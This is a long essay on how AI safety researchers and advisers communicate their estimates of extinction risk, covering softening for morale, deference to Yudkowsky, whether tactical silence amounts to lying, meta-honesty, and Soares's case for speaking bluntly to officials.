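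Softening for morale is similar to what she described, though she wasn't writing about morale. A researcher can follow the rule "I give my real estimate to anyone who asks" without knowing anything about the listener, but following the rule "I don't discourage anyone" requires predicting how each person will react. Participants in the climate experiment's forecasting exercise were bad at such predictions. The researcher can also never be sure they have been reassuring enough.

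One reviewer of Salamon's post agreed that upholding a standard differs from trying not to upset people, but doubted that "honour" and "PR" were the best names for the two. The reviewer thought her point about shadows was probably true of many people, and advised readers to check whether it was true of them. The reviewer also knew lots of people who were afraid to speak their minds, several of whom explicitly gave bad PR or "bad optics" as a reason. Someone else objected that some PR is a necessary evil, since a candidate for office has more to lose from a careless phrase than a small research group does. That seems right, but it is a reason to be careful with reporters, not with colleagues in a planning meeting.

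Another reviewer wrote in January 2023 that the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area had "quite a strange Status Hierarchy Thing going on" and that this was a significant barrier to progress. They didn't say which opinions the hierarchy favoured. Someone afraid of losing status might hide their pessimism at an AI company, or their optimism at a party of pessimists.

### Choosing the wrong work and ignoring good news

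Softened estimates can also lead people into the wrong jobs. Suppose a graduate can join either an AI safety project that would remove a fiftieth of the risk from AI or a biosecurity project that would cut the risk of an equally terrible pandemic by 0.6 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 60%, the safety project would cut it by 1.2 points, which makes it twice as good as the biosecurity project. If people tell the graduate the risk is 20%, the safety project seems to cut it by only 0.4 points, and biosecurity looks better. Exaggeration causes the opposite mistake by drawing people into AI safety when they would do more good elsewhere.

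The overall risk estimate matters less to someone who has already chosen to work on AI safety, because removing a fiftieth of the risk is better than removing a hundredth, however large the risk is. That person mostly needs to know why the risk is high. A team that hides its 60% estimate will probably hide its reasons too, and may let a new colleague spend a year on a technique everyone else has privately given up on.

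If people discover the softening, they also have reason to discount later good news. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a safety technique works. An honest colleague would announce success 80% of the time if it did and, by mistake, 10% of the time if it didn't. When they announce success, you should raise your estimate to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%.

Now suppose you have learned that this colleague sometimes announces success just to cheer people up, and you think there is an even chance that they are doing so today. You would then expect the announcement 90% of the time if the technique worked and 55% of the time if it didn't, so your estimate should rise only to

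0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55) = 62%.

A colleague who has softened their views for the sake of morale can no longer get people to believe in real progress, which is probably the best thing for morale. How much trust the colleague loses depends on how people react to being deceived. Some will forgive a kind exaggeration, while others will stop believing anything the colleague says.

Candour can also lose an organisation support. One LessWrong user recalled that "Death With Dignity" had led them to something like "giving up faith in" MIRI, because they no longer believed it was working on a plan that would solve the problem. But they had lost confidence in MIRI's plans rather than its honesty, so they would still have had reason to listen if MIRI later announced a breakthrough.

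### Pessimism by deference

People can also adopt a high risk estimate because someone they admire holds it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made this complaint in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), most of which he wrote after "Death With Dignity" appeared. He took AI risk very seriously but thought a fair number of people were "more freaked out than they need to be", partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky or to others who did. He worried most about newcomers, who may not realise how widely opinions in the field vary. He expected the high estimates, if wrong, to cause anxiety, make the community look cultish and lead people to neglect other dangers.

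Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a habit of dramatic overconfidence. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself, and he treated computing power and data as much less important than they have turned out to be.

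Garfinkel described these examples as cherry-picked and said there was roughly a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he later conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

One alignment researcher replied that original thinkers will always have made some bad predictions, and that most other people have better records only because they never made big claims. This researcher would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's, while allowing for overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually good at finding important ideas without being unusually good at assigning probabilities to them. He thought the community had by then accepted that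 AI risk was serious and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%. Garfinkel seems right about this question, because Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments but a much weaker reason for adopting his probability estimate.

The same critic noticed a problem with judging people by their track records. Someone who reports their own view will sometimes be badly wrong in public, and so will look less sensible than someone who reports an average of everyone's views. If people defer to whoever looks sensible, they will be deferring to people who are themselves deferring. A community that wants independent impressions therefore has to avoid punishing people too severely for giving them.

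Garfinkel's main evidence of deference was the reaction to "Death With Dignity". He thought a post with so few new arguments could never have drawn that reaction if an unknown writer had written it. He is probably right, but people can react strongly to a post without agreeing with it. Many of the most popular comments rejected the post's mood or its certainty. Readers also learned that the founder of the field had lost hope, which was news whether or not they shared his view.

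Deference to Yudkowsky has also spread mistakes unrelated to pessimism. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, recalled that when he explained why he worked on decision theory, he used to give a long account of how it might help people set an AI's values. He wished he had admitted that his main reason was Yudkowsky's interest in the subject, along with his own curiosity and mathematical training. He thought deference had led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. He also suspected that the consensus on AGI arriving within a decade was weaker than it looked, since many people held that view only because others did.

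Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect people to stop deferring, since nobody can become an expert on everything. He wants them to say whose view they are relying on, so that critics can argue with that person instead of with "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, was less forgiving. He thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time, and that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the questions first. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and not discouraging people from deferring to him. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a whole career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them as a beginner. So disclosing deference helps most with newcomers. Someone who has spent ten years in the field and still relies on Yudkowsky's estimate should probably examine the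 arguments.

A group can also become more pessimistic without anyone changing their mind. In a group of 100 safety researchers, half might put the risk at 10% and half at 50%, for an average of 30%. If a fifth of the less worried half leave for other work each year, but only a twentieth of the more worried half do, about 16 of the first group and 39 of the second remain after five years, and their average estimate is 38%. A newcomer would be wrong to think the researchers had become more pessimistic through experience, because the average rose only as a result of who left. But if despair makes pessimists more likely than others to quit, as people who worry about morale expect, the average will fall instead.

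### Ng on the rewards for doomsaying

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, thinks people also gain from sounding alarmed. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in the newsletter The Batch, he writes that AI companies can use fear to push for rules that burden their competitors, and that entrepreneurs can impress investors by suggesting their technology is powerful enough to destroy the world. He adds that warnings attract attention with little effort and let a company or politician pose as a saviour, and that people who sell help with regulation benefit when there is more of it.

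Most of these rewards go to companies and public figures. Ng's account of how individuals become more extreme applies better to researchers. He says he has seen people begin with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such statements, they feel obliged to stay consistent with them.

Upvotes on a forum could certainly push people towards alarm, but praise can push them towards reassurance in the same way. A researcher whose calm remarks win applause at technology conferences will also find it hard to change their mind in public. And a person may become more alarmed because they have seen more evidence. To tell whether praise or evidence is responsible, someone would have to check whether people's estimates of risk rise more after praise than after relevant news.

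Ng warns that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives, and says he prefers to argue about a policy's merits. He also discloses that he strongly supports open-source AI, which some of the safety rules he opposes would restrict. His list is a good reason to check a warning carefully, but it can't show that the warning is false, since people can profit from telling the truth. An earlier letter, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, argues that talk of extinction is scaring young people away from AI. If so, the field's outlook could become calmer or gloomier, depending on whether it loses the most anxious students or those who find the talk silly.

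### What people have measured

Deference seems to be the only one of these mechanisms that anyone has measured directly in this community, though on a different question. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whose judgement they relied on most for AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, and the surveyors found more variety in the answers than they had expected.

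This is mild evidence that not everyone was copying Yudkowsky, but anyone could take the survey, and the organisers suspected that people with their own forecasts were keener to respond, partly because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. They also thought that some of the people respondents named were deferring to others on the list. A person might also follow Cotra on dates and Yudkowsky on doom, or absorb someone's pessimism without noticing.

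Public estimates may also understate the risk. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on AI risk, noticed that the answers were notably higher than the published estimates of the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Toby Ord. We would expect this gap if people soften their views for publication, but it could also exist without any softening. Carlsmith's estimate covered only one type of catastrophe before 2070, and the commenter told readers to take the comparison "with oodles of salt".

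People have offered arguments and anecdotes about planning on stacked assumptions, losing trust after a discovered deception, and becoming more alarmist for praise. A fairly cheap survey could test some of the other claims. It would ask researchers for their independent impression of AI risk and for an all-things-considered estimate that takes their peers' views into account. They would answer anonymously first, then again some months later under their own names for colleagues to see. If the named estimates were lower, the researchers would probably be softening their views. If they were higher, the researchers would be under pressure to sound worried. The gap between each person's two anonymous figures would show how much of the field's pessimism or optimism people had borrowed from one another.

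## Is tactical silence about the risk a form of lying?

People can mislead the public about AI risk without saying anything false, for example by campaigning for modest safety rules and never mentioning that they would rather nobody built the technology at all. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, called this lying in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had been asking politicians and investors about a halt to AGI development, and thought that people in AI safety who kept quiet were among their biggest obstacles.

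### The argument premise by premise

Leahy and Alfour said that too many people they met reasoned the same way. These people thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but wasn't going to happen, and that if they asked for it, officials would find them extreme and ignore them on policies that could pass. So they supported something milder and chose their words tactically, while avoiding outright lies.

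The case against these people has five premises:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all AGI progress, and that carrying on has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone.
2. They keep this quiet and speak up much more for milder policies.
3. Listeners conclude that the field sees an acceptable way to continue.
4. Hiding beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever the intention.
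5. Each person who does this makes honesty more costly for everyone else.

Leahy and Alfour conclude that people should publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters, even if they think honesty makes doom more likely. In the pair's view, speaking tactically has larger side effects than the speakers expect, partly because junior people copy leaders and funders.

Their evidence for the third premise is first-hand. People they lobbied told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping now. They also said that AI companies used this against them. As campaigners for a halt, they had a reason to blame the people who wouldn't join them, but it is easy to believe that officials drew this conclusion.

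The fifth premise has some independent support. Eli Tyre interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and he described their views in the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Nearly all of them worried that clumsy newcomers would "poison the well" by making officials associate a good proposal with fools. Tyre guessed that this fear also led people to reveal less of what they believed. Another commenter recalled a senior governance figure calling it stupid to write the 2023 open letter for a pause, just before the letter came out.

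As with Kuran's citizens, each person who stays silent makes the next person who speaks honestly look stranger. Tyre thought the claim that the risk of extinction is greater than 10% would sound much less weird coming from 50 people at well-known organisations than from Yudkowsky alone. But he had also heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to a serious worry about AI takeover, and he acknowledged that the policy specialists knew far more about officials than he did.

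### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one believes to be false, normally in order to deceive. Misleading someone means giving them a false belief in any way, including by saying something true. Withholding means not telling them something, which may leave them with a false belief or no belief about it.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul describes a dying woman who asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son yesterday, when he was healthy, but knows that he has since been killed. If the doctor replies that the son was fine yesterday, the woman will die believing he is alive, though the doctor hasn't lied. Saul argues that misleading people is not, in general, morally better than lying.

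On the usual definition, Leahy and Alfour are wrong to say that all misleading concealment is lying. But if Saul is right, this does little to help the tactical speakers. Leahy and Alfour could replace "lying" with "misleading" throughout and keep most of their argument. Some researchers already define dishonesty broadly. According to the University of Chicago's business school, Huppert and Levine define it as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging questions.

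A broad definition can easily cover too much, however. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that he takes an iron supplement once a week. If he doesn't mention this, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take one, but nobody would accuse him of deceiving them.

Filan suggested using the philosopher Paul Grice's work to narrow the definition. Grice observed that people in a conversation expect each other to provide as much information as its purpose requires. Silence therefore misleads only when the listener would have expected to hear about the matter. Filan doesn't mislead his acquaintances by not listing his supplements, because they don't expect him to. But a senator who asks an AI safety expert which dangers should worry Congress expects to hear about extinction if the expert thinks it likely.

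### Did Christiano and the others hide their views?

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company's commitment to continue development only with safety measures that match its models' capabilities. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to meet stricter security standards if its models reached specified test results. It also had to define the next danger level, and get its board's approval, before going further.

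Leahy and Alfour thought that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) gave companies a respectable excuse to continue AI development. They complained that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's organisation, had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Christiano, and invited him to prove them wrong by saying publicly that a saner world would stop.

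Christiano had certainly not been silent about the risk. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out estimates he had published:

- AI takeover: 22%
- most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%
- humanity irreversibly messing up its future within those ten years: 46%

He had also said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, as Futurism reported.

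Leahy was in a good position to know this. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, described a truck that the campaign group Control AI had hired to circle Parliament Square in London. It played a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Neyman later added that The Guardian had confirmed Leahy was one of the people behind Control AI. So Leahy's campaign was publicising Christiano's pessimism at about the time he accused Christiano of silence.

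The accusation was mainly about a pause, though, and someone can be open about a danger but silent about the remedy. Christiano replied within about a day with a link to a post he had written the week before because several people had asked for his views. In that post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately and wait until people were better prepared. He said he had never hidden his views on the dangers or on the advantages of going more slowly.

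Christiano's support for RSPs was also more than a way to seem moderate. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce the risk further, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without clearer evidence of danger. If only Western companies paused, development might move to countries with laxer rules, or race ahead later using hardware that had piled up in the meantime. He estimated that very good RSPs, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. (He told a sceptical commenter that he was assuming international regulation as well.)

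A tenfold cut would bring a 10% risk down to 1%. Christiano thought people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible". He conceded that the name "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) might be wrong and worried that it could give people a false sense of security, which is close to Leahy and Alfour's complaint that RSPs make continued development look acceptable. But the charge that he concealed his beliefs mostly fails. At most, Leahy and Alfour could say that he should have written down his view of a pause earlier.

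The charge fits Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy somewhat better. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, and a reader asked how much this explained his preference for responsible scaling policies over an immediate pause.

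Karnofsky had spent months helping to get companies to adopt RSPs before he wrote this, and people had told him it would help if he said where he stood on a pause. He worried that others might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to things he supported. This worry is very close to Leahy and Alfour's third premise. But he was unsure whether the partial pauses governments might realistically adopt would do more good than harm, and he didn't think he had been hiding a settled demand.

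Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied under Leahy and Alfour's post that he would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years. Tyre pointed out that Hubinger had already praised advocacy for a pause in the first sentence of a post about RSPs, so he is a poor example of silence.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the people being criticized held the belief they were accused of hiding. He put his own p(doom) at 35%, though he said he hadn't thought carefully about his numbers. He thought good RSPs, if a regulator required them, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by forcing a pause when needed. Someone with these estimates is very worried about AI but rejects the claim that the risk must exceed 10% unless everyone stops now. If many RSP supporters think like Greenblatt, their support is sincere, and Leahy and Alfour are wrong to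 treat their disagreement as concealment.

Neyman argued that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without very strong evidence, because discussion becomes almost impossible once you treat the other person's words as calculated moves. He thought Leahy and Alfour should have told Christiano their suspicions in a public dialogue and asked for his side. Neyman was Christiano's colleague and therefore not neutral, but his argument seems right. Christiano and Karnofsky both published their views after people asked them to, which suggests that asking would have achieved much of what the accusation was meant to achieve.

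### Wanting $20 and asking for $15

Leahy and Alfour also posted their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a popular reply, one commenter compared RSP supporters to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. The commenter saw nothing dishonest in this unless the campaigner elsewhere misrepresented their preference for $20.

So merely supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Seth Herd, another commenter, described a similar position that he heard from most serious AI safety people. They think humanity should shut down AGI development but can't, and that a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, so they don't know what to advocate. Someone can hold all these beliefs and support RSPs without contradicting themselves.

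Wage campaigners can stay silent about wanting more without misleading people, because people know that campaigners often ask for less than they want. But few officials know that a researcher who praises responsible scaling policies (RSPs) may privately prefer a global halt. The researcher's silence can therefore mislead an official, who could easily take the praise to mean that RSPs make continued development safe enough.

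How the campaigner argues for the compromise also matters. They can honestly say that $15 would make people better off. But if they say that a family can live comfortably on $15, when they think it takes $20, they are misleading people about the policy as well as about their preferences. Greenblatt and the commenter Joe Collman had a similar disagreement about ARC's phrase "pragmatic middle ground". Greenblatt said the phrase didn't imply that there were no better options. Collman replied that it suggested a pause was too extreme even to discuss. Greenblatt partly conceded, saying it would have been better if ARC had noted that the conclusion wasn't obvious.

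Collman recommended that organisations state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently asking for. An RSP supporter could do this with little room for misunderstanding by writing, "We would prefer a global pause. We don't expect governments to agree to one, so we are asking for these rules now."

Hubinger objected to making everyone say this. He thought climate scientists had helped by saying the danger was real, but that pressure on them to say shrinking the economy would solve climate change had hurt the cause, even if the claim was true. Collman answered that someone can say a policy would solve the problem without endorsing it. Collman seems right, since the two sentences above don't ask anyone for a pause. Hubinger's worry is about how audiences react, which is separate from honesty.

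Most people don't have to volunteer their first choice, as long as they answer truthfully when asked. But someone whose job is to advise officials on the dangers of AI can't reasonably wait for the question, because officials who have never heard of AI takeover won't know to ask about it. One commenter imagined officials asking after an AI disaster why nobody had told them, and it would be a poor defence to say that the officials hadn't used the right words.

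### Alfour's reply to his critics

Alfour wrote a follow-up for readers who had tried to apply the argument but were confused by it. Some people had told him that lies of omission aren't lies, but he kept his broad definition of a lie as "anti-information", meaning communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, the campaigner who wants $20 but asks for $15 is honest if the audience can still work out the real goal, and lying if the campaign predictably convinces people that $20 isn't the goal.

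Alfour also softened the theory by accepting that lying can be justified, as when a murderer asks where your friend is, and that bluffing in a game is harmless. He thought a celebrity may lie about whether they are gay if they can't otherwise avoid the question, because the public has no right to know. He also thought people can lie by accident, since he used "liar" for someone with a predictable pattern of misleading others, whatever they intend. His example was a colleague who missed five of their own deadlines in a row, each time promising that the next one was definite. By the fifth, the colleague could have realized with a moment's thought that the promise was worthless.

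One critic asked who has to be able to predict the false belief. If the speaker must foresee it, nobody can lie by accident, but a listener who can foresee it will discount what they hear and won't be misled. The deadline example suggests requiring only that the speaker could have foreseen it with a little thought, which is a sensible standard for carelessness.

It is a bad standard for calling someone a liar, though, because most people who hear that Christiano lied will think he said something he knew to be false. Leahy and Alfour could easily have predicted this, so by Alfour's own definition the accusation looks like a lie. Collman had made a similar point about their phrase "lying for personal gain". Readers would naturally take it to mean selfishness, but the gain may be influence, which many tactical speakers seek to prevent a catastrophe.

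### Honesty about when one would conceal

Yudkowsky (2018) does not think that people must reveal everything. In *Meta-Honesty*, he discusses a code that only forbids saying false things, and worries that it favours people who are quick with words and whose friends tolerate odd answers. Most people can't avoid saying "Fine" when someone asks how they are, even when it isn't true. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply to Yudkowsky, adds that the ambiguity of words makes it unclear what counts as literally false. A clever person can keep this code and still mislead almost anyone.

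Another option is always to refuse to confirm or deny, whether or not there is anything to hide. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could do this consistently, because they would have to refuse in every situation where some other version of themselves might have had a secret. Take 100 researchers, 30 of whom think that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. If only those 30 decline to give a p(doom), anyone who notices the pattern can identify every pessimist. If half of the other 70 also decline, 65 people decline in total, and the chance that any one of them is a pessimist is

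30 / (30 + 35) = 46%.

That is still well above the 30% in the whole group. A refusal is evidence of pessimism unless optimists refuse at least as often as pessimists, and optimists have little reason to refuse.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed meta-honesty, a code under which people may sometimes lie or conceal things but must be honest about when they would do so. *Meta-Honesty*, a short LessWrong guide to the idea, gives the example of someone who says openly that they would lie to an axe-wielding murderer looking for their friend. Yudkowsky also said that before telling a lie, people should ask whether they would publicly defend the situation as one in which unusually honest people should lie.

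The murderer case passes easily, because people can defend that lie in advance and the lie still works on a murderer who hasn't heard them. Tactical silence about AI does much worse, because an adviser would have to say in public, "I think honest people should hide a 60% risk of extinction from elected officials if they would lose influence by mentioning it." Any official who read this would stop trusting the adviser's calm briefings.

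An official could also ask, "If you thought this technology would probably kill us all, would you tell me?" A meta-honest adviser would have to answer truthfully, and the official would then know how much reassurance to take from the adviser's silence. But this protects only officials who think to ask and who know that the adviser follows the code.

### A staffer, a researcher and an adviser

Suppose a congressional staffer working on a bill to regulate powerful AI talks only about bioweapons. The staffer does think AI could help someone build one, but is more worried about AI systems taking control. Tyre thought many people in AI policy were in this position, though he admitted some would deny it. He didn't call it lying, because the bioweapons danger is real and people in politics often leave things out. He would call it lying if the staffer was asked directly about AI takeover and made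 the risk sound lower than they believed.

Whether the staffer misleads anyone depends on what is being decided. In a meeting about laboratory security, nobody would expect to hear about AI takeover. But suppose a senator asks whether the bill would deal with the worst dangers, and the bill only requires companies to test whether their models can help make pathogens. If the staffer just says that the tests are excellent, the senator will probably vote for the bill believing that it deals with the worst dangers, which the staffer thinks is false. The staffer could say instead, "Bioweapons are the danger I can document best. I'm more worried about losing control of these systems, and this bill doesn't cover that."

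A researcher who declines to give a number can still describe their view in words. But nobody knows the future, so "I don't know" can be true and still leave a false impression. At a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, answered a question about the risk from AGI and how soon it might matter by saying that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question. He then suggested some precautions.

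Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this answer misrepresented what Matheny believed. Another commenter, Arthur Conmy, pointed out that the senator had ended by asking about timing, and that Matheny seemed to be answering that. Ben Pace went back to the recording and found that the two witnesses before Matheny had played down apocalyptic risks. He concluded that Matheny had avoided the subject without lying.

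They were all guessing at Matheny's private views, so the exchange can't show that he deceived anyone. But a researcher who was privately alarmed could answer better. Tyre suggested saying that forecasting is very difficult and that they can't speak with confidence, but that after years of following the subject, they find the catastrophic concerns credible. A senator would learn much more from that answer, which doesn't require a number.

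An adviser who says the risk is small while believing it is large is lying by any of these definitions. They could argue that the lie was justified, but would then have to defend it as Yudkowsky requires. However, an adviser can honestly tell a minister that they think the risk is fairly small if their independent impression is 60% but their all-things-considered estimate, after adjusting for other experts' views, is 5%. If the minister asks for their own assessment of the arguments, they should mention the 60%.

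Some omissions are easy to justify. *Deep Honesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a traveller who tells a border official that they are visiting friends and doesn't explain the conference they are attending. The official is happy with the short answer. But the essay warns that in public messaging, the most capable listeners are especially likely to notice a disingenuous pitch. They have little reason to complain, so the speaker loses them without finding out why.

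People can also check themselves by comparing what they say in public with what they say in private. *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. An adviser who tells friends that AI will probably kill everyone but tells ministers only about deepfakes should at least be able to explain the difference.

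### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Climate scientists faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists are bound to tell the whole truth, with all their doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also want to reduce the danger, which requires public support and media coverage. He said this pushes them to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

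Critics often quoted the part about scary scenarios and left out the final sentence. Schneider complained that this made him seem to recommend exaggeration, when he had been describing a temptation and hoping scientists would resist it. The critics used his own words, so they didn't necessarily lie about what he said, but they misled their readers by omission, much as the staffer misleads the senator.

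The complaint is fair, although his remark was ambiguous. A "balance" between honesty and effectiveness sounds as if a scientist might give up some of one to get more of the other. His hope that scientists would be both honest and effective leaves open what they should do when they can't be both.

Schneider was tempted to leave out his doubts to sound more alarming. Many AI pessimists have the opposite temptation, to leave out their worst fears so that they sound more reasonable, but his practical advice works for them too. He recommended short, vivid statements that convey both the urgency and the uncertainty, backed up by longer articles and books with the details. An AI researcher with two minutes in front of a committee can't explain every route to extinction. But they can say in one sentence that they think it is a serious possibility, spend the rest of the time on the bill, and leave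 the committee a longer document with their estimate, their reasons and the policy they would ideally choose.

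## Does blunt talk of extinction persuade officials and the public?

Many people in AI policy talk about milder risks because a researcher who honestly warns a committee about human extinction may lose its attention. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks they have misjudged their audience. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he called many people in the AI safety community "far too cowardly" and urged them to say what they believe, especially if they work in policy.

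### Embarrassment and suspicion

Soares thinks listeners copy the speaker's embarrassment, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He thinks they are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker presents it as a serious and widely shared worry. When someone is dismissive, he suggests reminding them that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies are worried too, and asking what they know that the laureates and executives don't. One commenter replied that officials hear contradictory claims from experts all the time, so a speaker still has to be able to explain the danger.

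He also thinks mild proposals, such as asking companies for annual reports, sound suspicious from someone who fears extinction. Listeners may suspect another motive, such as protecting established companies from competition. Soares adds in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that arguments about secondary dangers never quite make sense, for the same reasons that the speaker considers those dangers secondary. He also doubts there is time to lead people gradually from concern about deepfakes to concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

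Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the main problem in plain words. This doesn't require rudeness, and he is happy for someone to tell a senator that the two of them can disagree and still work together on other things. One of his examples is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He considers it cowardly to say that even a very small chance of catastrophe deserves attention when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Saying this may also be unpersuasive because, as a commenter pointed out, people hear about tiny chances of huge disasters all the time and have learned to ignore them.

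Soares's best story is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

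At least one politician was therefore more alarmed than his advisers dared to sound. But Soares can't share most details of such dinners, and sceptics have told him that officials probably just say what their supporters want to hear. Politicians have an obvious reason to sound worried when they dine with people who worry about AI.

Malo Bourgon, who succeeded Soares as head of MIRI, was similarly surprised at a US Senate forum on AI in 2023. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), while senators and their staff took notes. An expert who had planned to avoid the subject would have had to answer or dodge the question.

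### Five of seven

Soares had better evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, which was due out a few months after the essay. They had sent it to potential endorsers, and he reported how each group responded.

| Whom they approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (seven, as Soares remembers it) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time |
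| People they could reach through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most gave a solid endorsement |
| Famous people they emailed without an introduction | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book in private |

Soares had expected much less from the national security professionals. But the seven weren't a random sample of their profession, since the book's backers presumably approached people they thought might respond. Even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise between about 29% and 96%.

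Soares reproduces endorsements from six people with national security backgrounds. All six appear to have left government, so they can praise an alarming book without worrying about voters or superiors. Sitting politicians mostly wouldn't comment, and Soares acknowledges that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. The campaign for blunt speech had therefore done worst with lawmakers.

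Not everyone who praised the book accepted its forecast. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised the president on national security, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". He admitted that this might be a failure of imagination, and thought the book's proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration. His statement may be the most encouraging one for people who favour candour, because he took the book's proposals seriously despite doubting its forecast.

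A LessWrong moderator who promoted the essay on the site found its argument "only moderately convincing", because so much depended on how the endorsements were collected. Someone on the book's side said in the same thread that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the team had shown only the best ones. The endorsements are reasonable evidence that respected people will put their names to a warning of extinction, but they don't show that these people prefer blunt warnings to mild ones, because nobody asked them to endorse a milder book.

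### One defeat and two explanations

Soares and a friend also drew opposite lessons from the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the friend had helped draft. By Soares's account, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

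The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weaker. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry, which Soares took as a sign that they hadn't understood what the bill's supporters feared.

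As Soares acknowledged, both of them would have expected a veto, so it doesn't show who was right. The quotations don't help much either, since Cruz and Vance might have said the same about a bill that mentioned extinction throughout.

Soares treats ambiguous reactions from officials as encouraging. When Cruz dismissively asked Elon Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, some of Soares's friends were discouraged, but Soares was pleased that Cruz was thinking about the subject. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone. When an interviewer then asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares counted that as progress too. He may be right, but if he counts both mockery and reluctance as good signs, it is unclear what response would persuade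 him that bluntness doesn't work.

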